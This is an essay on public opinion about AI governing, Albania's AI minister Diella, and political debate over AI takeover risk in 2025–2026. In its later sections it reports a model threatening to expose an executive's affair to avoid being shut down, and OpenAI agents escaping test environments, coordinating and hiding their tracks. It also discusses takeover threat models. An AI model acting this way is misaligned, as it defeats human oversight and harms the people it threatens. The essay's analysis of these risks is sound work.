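The project seems to have misread its own 58% figure. Its *Democracy and AI* gives 58% as the share of people who think AI could make better decisions than their local elected representatives. But the project's research director, Zarinah Agnew, puts the share who prefer AI's judgement to their government's at 37%, and Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives nearly 38% for a round with 1,052 participants. *Democracy and AI* probably used the trust figure by mistake.

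People can think AI could make better decisions without wanting it to decide for them. In one survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions than elected representatives, but only 3.7% chose an AI to make community decisions for them. Even if everyone who chose an AI also rated it above their representatives, about nine in ten of those who rated it higher wanted some other arrangement. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, so many people seem to dislike handing over decisions to anybody.

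National totals can't show whether people who distrust politicians are more likely to support AI rule. They show that many people distrust politicians and that some people would accept AI government, but the two groups might overlap only a little. To find out, a pollster would have to compare the answers of trusting and distrustful people in the same sample, ideally controlling for age and how much they use AI.

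Some of the results don't fit the distrust explanation well. According to The Christian Post's *Survey*, 55% of the young conservatives in the Heartland poll backed AI control of policy, compared with 41% of the whole sample. The poll was taken in autumn 2025, when Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. If support for AI were mainly a protest against whoever is in power, conservatives should have supported it less than others did. But they might distrust government whoever runs it, or feel let down by their own side, as Rogan did. Distrust alone also doesn't easily explain why support in 2021 was 75% in China but 40% in the United States, where complaints about politicians are common.

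Rasmussen also asked its respondents whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. Comparing those answers with support for AI control could begin to show whether that support is related to trust in politicians, though approval of one president is a crude measure of such trust.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in giving an AI system a government post. The system, Diella, started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents and services online. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister. Rama said it would decide all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and make them "100-percent corruption-free", Dawn (2025) reported.

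This applies Rogan's point that AI is "not going to be greedy" to a specific job. An official who awards contracts may take a bribe or favour a relative, whereas software gains nothing from either. Fixed criteria and a digital record of each decision would also leave officials less room to cheat. Albania has a strong reason to want this. According to Tirana Times, several former ministers were in prison or on trial, and the capital's mayor, a close ally of Rama, had been jailed on corruption charges. Fortune (2025) reported that Rama, whose country is trying to join the European Union by 2030, also told parliament that Diella would make government faster and fully transparent.

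Diella's power to make decisions is much less clear. The presidential decree that appointed the government gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, so a human politician answers for whatever it does. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) described a more modest plan in which Diella would eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. The government had promised that auditors could check Diella's decisions but had not fully explained how tenders would be overseen.

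On 17 November 2026, Rama announced a second assistant called Gjoni, which would also work on procurement. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes him describing a time when the two would have much more command of the process. He hoped losing bidders would then accept the result as fair, because they could check the record themselves. Fourteen months after the promise about "all decisions", the main transfer of power had still not happened.

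Of the four levels, Diella began at running services, and its promised job is still mostly at that level, since humans would decide what the state buys and under which rules. The government also plans 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, which the law firm McCarthy Tétrault says would record sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses in debates. These assistants would be at the level of advice, and nothing in the scheme involves commanding force.

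Critics objected to the appointment from the start, and Gazmend Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democrats in parliament, considered it unconstitutional. In September 2025, Rama played a video of Diella telling parliament, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", according to DW. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The cabinet's programme still passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The opposition said the government would use Diella to hide corruption but, according to Fortune, didn't explain how.

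On 16 December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors announced findings about how Diella's developer, the National Agency for the Information Society, had run its tenders. Tirana Times reported that two of the agency's senior officials were placed under house arrest. By August 2026, prosecutors had accused senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some as cash in wine boxes. No court had yet ruled on the accusations, and IntelliNews reported that nobody had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

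The allegations therefore don't show that Diella is corrupt, but they expose a gap in Rama's argument. He treats corruption as a weakness of whoever picks the winner, yet people still write the requirements for each contract, enter the data and maintain the software. If those people are dishonest, even an incorruptible machine may pick the company they wanted. Rogan's AI president would have the same problem, with far more at stake.

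The case is also weak evidence of what Albanians want. Rama chose to appoint Diella, and his majority in parliament approved a whole government programme, so nobody voted specifically on AI government. The Albanian actor Anila Bisha has objected in court, but for a more personal reason. She had agreed to lend her face and voice to the website's assistant for a year, and according to DW she says nobody told her that the avatar would become a minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

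### A considered wish or a protest?

A voter who tells a pollster that AI should replace most lawmakers may only be expressing a low opinion of lawmakers, without wanting AI to govern.

The surveys fit this reading fairly well. In 2021, IE asked what would most improve people's belief in democracy, and both Europeans and Americans put ending corruption first. They want that from any government, and an algorithm in parliament may appeal to them mainly as a way to get it. Far more people rate AI above politicians than would choose to be governed by it, so the high ratings also look more like dissatisfaction with politicians than support for AI government.

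Some people may still sincerely want AI to govern. About 4% chose the strongest option in both the Pew and Global Dialogues surveys, even though milder ones were available. The questions differed, so the match may be partly luck, and a few per cent of any sample will choose almost any option. But there is no reason to assume that every supporter is joking or angry, and disappointment with politicians can lead someone to a considered view.

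A better survey could separate the two motives by varying the human alternative. Pollsters would randomly assign people to choose between an AI and either their present lawmakers or lawmakers who were honest and competent. If support for the AI were much lower in the second group, most of it would be a protest against present lawmakers, but if support were about the same in both groups, people would want AI to rule for its own sake.

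The pollster should then ask the remaining supporters whether they would still choose the AI if people could never take the power back. Many might happily try an AI government for four years, as they would a new party, without having considered that it could be permanent. Someone who still says yes wants an AI takeover, and we can't tell from existing polls how many such people there are.

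## On what grounds do public figures dismiss the takeover argument?

Public figures who dismiss the takeover argument usually do so on one of four grounds. Some say the danger is not real. Others say AI companies exaggerate it to sell their products, that it distracts from the harm AI already does, or that people should fear the owners of AI more than the machines. Only the first contradicts the argument itself. The journalist Jonathan Cook, for example, blames billionaires but accepts much of the argument.

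### The danger is unreal

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and other bad things were a hoax, and he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The same day he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

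Trump gave no reason for thinking that AI couldn't take over. He grouped the idea with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, which shows his supporters whom to blame for it but doesn't address how AI works. He also undercut his claim that it was a hoax by saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Perhaps he meant that AI companies can do ordinary harm, which a president can stop, but that machines seizing power is fiction.

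Neil Chilson, who works on technology policy, has a better argument. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted on the website This Is Common Sense, he objects that they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. This definition merges understanding and acting, which are different abilities. It makes the argument circular, because any sufficiently intelligent system then reshapes the world by definition. A historian can understand a war thoroughly without being able to command an army, and a machine might likewise answer every question brilliantly without ever acting on its own.

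Chilson is right that a definition can't settle what machines will do, but the takeover argument doesn't need the definition, because companies are deliberately building systems that act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* (Cook, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them had escaped from their closed test environments, worked together and hidden their tracks. OpenAI contained them, so this was a long way from a lasting takeover. Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, but this is a forecast. Sceptics such as Thorstad can no longer say that AI only understands things rather than acts, but they can still doubt that such failures will grow as large as Amodei fears.

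### Trump from September to November 2026

Trump's position was less settled than the word "hoax" suggests. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September, the day before those posts, he complained of "negative forces" predicting things that wouldn't happen but did not oppose some guardrails. So his softer remarks later in the autumn were partly a return to what he had said before.

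At the end of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord, which would in effect let the industry police itself. On 4 October he set up a task force under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and called it the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for AI. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. But Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and AP mentions no power to stop a company from building something dangerous.

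In early November, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Donald Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He said the dangers were manageable and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they didn't put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). In fact, China has regulated public chatbots since 2023, though largely to control their output.

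On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully. He then rejected regulation, but news outlets disagree about which kind. Business Standard's headline is *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), whereas Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also refers to global rules. The difference matters because a president who opposes only globalist regulation could still sign a strict American law. But Hürriyet Daily News also quotes him as opposing "anything to control and stifle SI", which suggests he would be unlikely to sign one.

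Over these two months, he went from denying the danger to saying that somebody had to manage it, although he never said that a takeover was one of the "bad elements". The government also gained a task force and a voluntary agreement with the companies. His focus on the race with China did not change. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he had posted in September, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), and he said then that only China was happy about the conspiracy. Days before the Shenzhen speech, his government moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, Business Standard reported.

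Trump also continued to prefer personal power to rules. In September he boasted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. In November he claimed that his team had been preparing to arrest the head of a top AI lab. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head of a Top*, says it isn't clear whether this is true. Even if it is, such a threat restrains one company only while the president cares about it, whereas a law would apply to all AI companies and remain in force after he leaves office.

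The argument about China is stronger than the claim that the danger is a hoax, because it works even if the danger is real. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, Americans would lose their lead and somebody would build dangerous AI anyway. Altman answered in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that the industry needed the government's help with international coordination. People who think nobody can control a superintelligence answer more bluntly that the winner of the race would lose control of it too. Either way, the solution is an agreement between the two countries. At the Shenzhen meeting Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, which is easy to do in a speech, but Trump made it harder to find out whether Xi meant it.

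### The warning is marketing

David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who advises Trump on AI, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. According to Basu, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested in September 2026 that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

O'Sullivan (2025), who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a more careful version of this argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He points out that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. By warning of catastrophe, he argues, they cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and a concentration of decisions in their own hands. The warning also makes their product seem more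 capable, since an investor who believes that AI could end the world will probably also believe that it can replace accounting staff.

If company leaders' warnings are advertising, they should come most often when the leaders have the most to sell, and the record doesn't follow that pattern closely. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" and signed the statement on extinction, as Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* reports. By that November, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, set out the risks of powerful AI but also told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant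 thinking about those risks in a quasi-religious way. Other executives with much to gain from hype have mocked the idea of an AI takeover. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that such fears were "more hysterical" than valid, and Huang has compared AI to a microwave oven.

The events of September 2026 fit the marketing charge even less well. Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI, Altman agreed with him, and both joined Musk in asking for more government oversight. ABC News reported that stocks slipped the following Monday because a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips and construction materials. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that Cook puts at $2 trillion, which made it an odd time to tell investors that the business should slow down. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into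 oblivion and bankruptcy". He was mocking their business sense, but his question is a good argument against the theory that their warnings are only marketing.

Cook also thinks the hype theory is mistaken. Companies that want to advertise a danger don't usually hide the best examples of it, and he writes that AI companies wanted to keep their trouble controlling their own systems out of the news until whistleblowers and others exposed it. They also lobbied furiously against the kind of legislation that these revelations made more likely.

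But he suggests a narrower charge that is harder to answer, which is that the heads of the companies spoke up because they needed to keep the public on their side and calm politicians to avoid outside regulation. About two weeks after he published this, the executives signed their voluntary accord at the White House. That is roughly what his theory predicts, but it would also have happened if they had sincerely wanted a law and Trump had refused to give them one. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still choose the remedy that suits his company. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) similarly allow in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the company heads may be self-serving, but they warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

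So the charge that these warnings are marketing is a good reason to be suspicious of the safeguards companies propose for themselves, but it doesn't give much reason to think they invented the danger. The charge is weaker still against people who no longer have a financial stake, such as Jacob Coxon, a researcher who gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned from the company in September.

### The warning is too vague

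The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz had a different complaint, accusing Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). She objected that he had said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly without offering "actual proof and receipts" of negligence that anyone could correct. She expected his post to make people more anxious and lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, agreed that Coxon wasn't a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

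Lorenz's complaint is about the quality of one warning, so she could be right about it whether or not AI is dangerous. It is fairer to some of Coxon's claims than to others. He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could do this, although his own estimate was for a full decade. His agreement is decent evidence of what some insiders think. Lorenz's complaint is fairer when applied to the accusation of irresponsibility. An insider could have described a skipped test or a warning that managers ignored, which regulators could have looked into. Without such details, the companies have nothing specific to answer.

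Forlini, who reports on AI for *Fortune*, largely shares this criticism, and borrowed a reality-television star's demand for receipts, timelines and screenshots. But she doesn't think Coxon did more harm than good. She credits him for giving up his shares, and suggests that his post's lack of detail may make it easier for other researchers to admit they are uneasy, because they won't feel they have to prove a case.

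Demanding documentary proof makes less sense against the takeover argument as a whole, because the argument is a prediction about systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers can only offer evidence about its separate steps, such as cases of agents escaping from a test. Policymakers often have to rely on this kind of evidence. For example, an engineer can close a bridge that is likely to collapse without first proving that somebody neglected it.

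### The warning distracts from present harms

The charge that the takeover argument is a distraction dates back at least to the 2023 statement on extinction. One day after that statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that signatories who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Since they weren't doing this, the paper reasoned, most of them presumably thought that runaway AI was still some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. In that case, it argued, society should give more weight to serious risks that were more urgent.

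This was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it depended on the danger being distant. Amodei now talks about months, and Hubinger about a decade. But the point about behaviour is still awkward for company leaders, because they keep building the systems they warn about.

O'Sullivan's version depends less on timing. He writes that people debating whether a future AI might eliminate humanity aren't discussing the algorithms that dictate Amazon warehouse workers' movements or the automated weapons that target Palestinian neighbourhoods. He thinks regulation also puts extreme risks ahead of present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest requirements on the largest models, and Britain created a taskforce for extreme risks. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blames the press. He thinks its obsession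 with doomsday diverts attention from a deadlier problem, that American public-interest regulators no longer function.

This charge is partly a moral claim that people who are suffering now should come before people who might suffer later. Someone could accept that and still want a few researchers to work on takeover. The charge also includes a testable factual claim, that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

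Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how they saw the various risks.

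The headlines warning of catastrophe increased participants' concern about it without reducing their concern about present harms, which worried them much more in any case. This is good evidence against the idea that such warnings distract ordinary readers by making them worry about extinction instead of discrimination.

But O'Sullivan and Bode are mostly complaining about institutions. Survey respondents can express both worries, but newspapers have limited front-page space and congressional committees can hold only so many hearings. The experiments didn't measure news coverage or lawmakers' time, so warnings about takeover could still push other stories and bills aside. Participants also saw only a few headlines, far less than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation. A proper test of the claim would compare the number of stories and hearings on, say, workplace surveillance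 before and after a surge of interest in extinction.

Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in 2025 and, according to ABC News, didn't issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. If rules about extreme risks had been crowding out protection for workers, removing them should have made room for it. Instead, the same government opposed most kinds of AI regulation. One repeal can't prove much, because the people who disliked the rules on extreme risks also disliked the others. But it suggests that efforts to address present harms faced a bigger obstacle than competition from the takeover argument. Bode's complaint supports this, since a regulator that doesn't function can't protect people from either danger.

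### The real danger is the owners

Tomlinson (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece for South Africa's *Daily Maverick*, says people should fear the billionaires and "tech bros" who control AI, and not necessarily AI itself. This is a fear of misuse rather than takeover. He begins with a passage from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* in which people turn their thinking over to machines, hoping to be free, but other men with machines enslave them. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent.

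Cook's essay appeared two days after Trump's "hoax" posts. Its full title says that superintelligent AI won't kill us because "dumb billionaires are doing that all by themselves". Cook argues that the super-rich have already wrecked the planet in pursuit of power and profit, and that AI gives them a new tool to finish destroying it.

Despite the essay's title, Cook accepts most of the first four steps of the takeover argument. He agrees that a superintelligence, if anyone can build one, would solve problems far better than any human, and that by definition nobody would know what it was up to. He says "we cannot begin to fathom" its goals, and that it would probably have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders. He treats the escape of OpenAI's agents as a real loss of control, and notes that no government agency is responsible for investigating such incidents the way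 one would investigate a plane crash. Someone who believes all this can still say that AI may never get that far, or that billionaires are the nearer danger, but has no grounds for promising that AI "won't kill us".

Cook's argument is strong as a claim about priority. The owners decide how fast to build and how much to test, so restraining them would reduce both dangers. People can also hold both fears, and Senator Bernie Sanders has voiced both.

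Fear of the billionaires who control AI and fear of AI itself become separate concerns once AI is capable enough. A billionaire can use an AI as a tool only while it does what he wants. If Cook is right that nobody would know what a superintelligence was doing, the billionaire who paid for it wouldn't know either, and he would have little more control over it than his critics do. Cook's ranking therefore makes most sense for today's AI, and less sense the closer companies get to superintelligence. The two fears also call for different remedies. Taking the AI companies into public ownership would meet much of Tomlinson's objection, and perhaps some of Torres's, but it would not help with a system that public officials couldn't control either.

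## Why have politicians and campaigners on both left and right taken up the warning?

Senator Bernie Sanders, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and many of their allies seem to have taken up the takeover warning largely because it strengthens a case they were already making against technology companies. Sanders fears both AI and the people who own it, and he had been attacking billionaires for decades before he said much about superintelligence. Bannon attacks Silicon Valley from the right. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also helped by writing a declaration that people on both sides could sign and later putting Sanders and Bannon on the same conference programme.

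### Bernie Sanders in 2026

Sanders's interest seems to owe a lot to Geoffrey Hinton. In his Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders mentions a public discussion with Hinton and warns that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet.

He made the whole case in a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, which the Congressional Record prints in full. Near the start he warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control and threaten the human race. But the first question he wanted Congress to ask was who was pushing AI and who would benefit. He answered that it was Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other billionaires, who wanted more wealth and power. He went on to discuss jobs, citing his own report that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American workers within a decade, and lonely teenagers who befriend chatbots. He then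 returned to the "existential threat" at more length.

He said humans might lose control because AI was moving quickly and even its makers didn't fully understand how it reached decisions. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain how AI would gain power. Doctors don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work either, but that doesn't give anaesthetics a way to take control. He came closer to an explanation when he added that AI can already lie, cheat and blackmail.

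At that stage he proposed stopping the construction of data centres. The bill he introduced on 25 March, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would keep the ban in place until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents this as a pause for "the safety of humanity" and a way to stop "billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" from deciding everyone's future. Data centres are a convenient target for both complaints, because people can oppose them over electricity bills, jobs or the survival of the species.

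On 29 April Sanders hosted a panel at the Capitol on AI's existential threat, with two researchers in North America and two in China. In his opening speech, transcribed on Dailymotion, he said that humanity could lose control of AI that was smarter than people. "In other words", he continued, the people with the most money and power were building "a runaway train with no brakes". Despite the phrase "in other words", he had moved from what machines might do to who is building them and how carelessly. Sanders regularly joins these two claims, which lets people who already distrust billionaires accept the warning without first forming a view about AI.

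Among Sanders's guests, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, repeated the argument that a smart AI with almost any goal would resist being shut down. He described an experiment in which a model learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m., found evidence of an executive's affair in the company's email, and threatened to expose him. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that companies were deliberately building agents to work for long periods without oversight. The Chinese guests were less gloomy on some points. Zeng Yi thought people might teach AI to be altruistic, and Xue Lan called the supposed race between China and America an "inaccurate narrative", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

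Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for inviting scientists from China. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, the two countries' scientists could talk too, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports.

In June, Sanders returned to the issue of ownership. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a plan to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies, so that the American people would have "control over the future of AI". Control here means owning the companies, whereas on the panel it had meant being able to stop a machine. These aims could conflict, because a public that owned half of OpenAI would have a financial reason to oppose the pause that Sanders also wanted.

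By August, Sanders had better evidence that companies could lose control of their systems, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. In a letter of 10 August to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) asked them to pause AI development. He quoted their companies' promises to do so and said the time had come to keep them. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta had said in 2025 that they would stop if a model reached a "critical" level of danger without adequate safeguards.

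He didn't show that it was. Each promise depends on a threshold the company set for itself, and his main evidence that models had crossed one was that the head of the CIA had compared them to "digital nuclear weapons". But the letter does expose a weakness in such promises, because the company that makes one also decides when it applies.

### The proposed ban

The letter ended with a threat that senators would act if the companies didn't. On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial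 Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

Sanders described superintelligence on X as a mind "smarter than any human" and beyond human control. Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it much more broadly, as a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test might cover products that people already use. On the day of the bill's announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning.

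The bill also prohibits systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Sanders had told the Senate in February that AI could already lie. If he was right, a strict reading of his bill would ban some existing models, a much bigger step than banning a future superintelligence.

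On 16 September Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who shared an hour. A week later he and Casar unveiled the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it had little chance in a Republican Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the present course.

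Electoral ambition may explain some of the wider interest. Cappelletti notes that possible 2028 presidential candidates had rushed out AI proposals in the preceding weeks. Ambition explains less of Sanders's interest, since he is 85 and had raised the subject long before September.

### An objection from Sanders's own side

Some of the angriest criticism of Sanders came from people who share his dislike of AI companies. On 4 May, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the April panel on their podcast and criticized them in detail. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University.

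Maréchal had recently attended a press conference where Sanders appeared with union leaders. She agreed with him that the industry plans to replace labour, but objected to his comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Those weapons exist, she said, and nobody thinks a bomb has intentions of its own, so responsibility stays with the people who build and use it. She argued that talk of AI escaping human control shifts the blame from the people who build and use AI to an imaginary being.

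This is a fair criticism of some of the panel's language, such as Krueger's line about "summoning an alien species". It is less fair to Sanders, who hardly ever mentions AI without blaming its owners. The bill he announced four months later doesn't excuse them either, since it would punish companies and send people to prison.

Bender also thought a treaty would work badly, because nuclear powers made promises about their own conduct, while an AI treaty would have governments promise to restrain private companies. But governments have already made a similar promise in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its members to stop private citizens from making chemical weapons.

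The critics' most persuasive arguments were about evidence. Bender called the blackmail test "interactive fiction" because the model was responding to a story that researchers had written. Hanna said that people put animals in cages because people like to dominate, so the zoo example is weak evidence about intelligence in general. Both replies weaken Tegmark's examples. But Bender also said that superintelligence was never going to happen, and she described AI agents as text generators that take random actions. They recorded the podcast two months before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents hid their cheating and coordinated against a real company. After that attack, "random" is no longer a good description of what agents do, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming.

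Maréchal also offered an explanation for Sanders's conversion. She said he knows the technology companies are harmful and treats the people who fear extinction from AI as friends because they are fighting some of those companies. She added that donors from effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, were spending heavily on congressional primaries. Her first explanation fits his speeches well. Money may have influenced other politicians, but she gave no evidence that it had influenced Sanders, and she admitted that nobody she had asked in Washington knew what had changed his mind.

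### Bannon, Beck, Cruz and Humans First

Bannon's complaint sounds much like Sanders's. In an interview with The New York Times in January 2025, he accused Silicon Valley of "technofeudalism", a system in which ordinary people become digital serfs. A few months later he told Axios that AI would eviscerate the entry-level office jobs that people need in their twenties. He also accuses the industry's leaders of transhumanism, the project of using technology to move beyond the human body and mind, which he opposes because he believes human nature should stay as it is.

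Glenn Beck, the conservative radio host, worries more about freedom. In *Dark Future* (2023), he and Justin Haskins warn that governments, banks and large companies will misuse AI and other new technologies to control how people live. Beck doesn't object to AI itself, and has promoted an AI version of George Washington.

Politicians who warn of AI catastrophe don't necessarily accept the takeover argument. In 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas, championed the ban on state AI laws that appalled Joe Rogan, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In September 2026 he said he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. This was a real change of emphasis, but a terrorist using a chatbot to make a virus would be a case of human misuse, not AI takeover. Josh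 Hawley of Missouri came closer to warning about loss of control. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* quotes him demanding details of AI models "going rogue" and calling OpenAI's conduct "reckless". Hawley has also made AI a family issue by proposing to keep AI companions away from children.

Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, came to AI from the Tea Party, the movement that fought the growth of the federal government after 2009. She objected to Rogan's idea of government by AI partly on religious grounds, saying AI has no soul, and partly on political grounds, saying it doesn't answer to the American people.

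Other religious conservatives have addressed uncontrollable AI more directly. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote a letter to Donald Trump that supported AI tools that cure diseases but opposed autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

Pope Leo XIV treats human control of AI mainly as a question of responsibility. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he wrote that political and military leaders increasingly leave decisions about life and death to machines, and so avoid answering for them. On this view, delegating such a decision is wrong even if the machine makes no mistakes, because a person ought to bear moral responsibility for killing. Since the leaders he criticises give up control by choice, his argument applies directly to Rogan's hope that AI could run the world's armies, but it is not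 a reason to think that AI would seize them.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would remain until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Sanders's later bill has no such conditions, and its definition of superintelligence is much easier to meet.

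Besides Bannon and Beck, the outsiders who signed included Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. They could sign without agreeing about the danger, because the statement's short preamble mentions economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedom and dignity, national security and extinction. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", which could be about jobs, extinction or something in between. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising, neither of which requires superintelligence.

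The second condition probably helped attract populists, because it gives the public a veto that experts couldn't override. But the statement doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree or how anyone would measure public support.

With the statement, the institute published a poll it had sponsored of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the existing course, which the poll described as fast and unregulated. The wording matters, since few people would ask for something described as unproven and uncontrollable. The 64% also includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would welcome superintelligence after enough testing.

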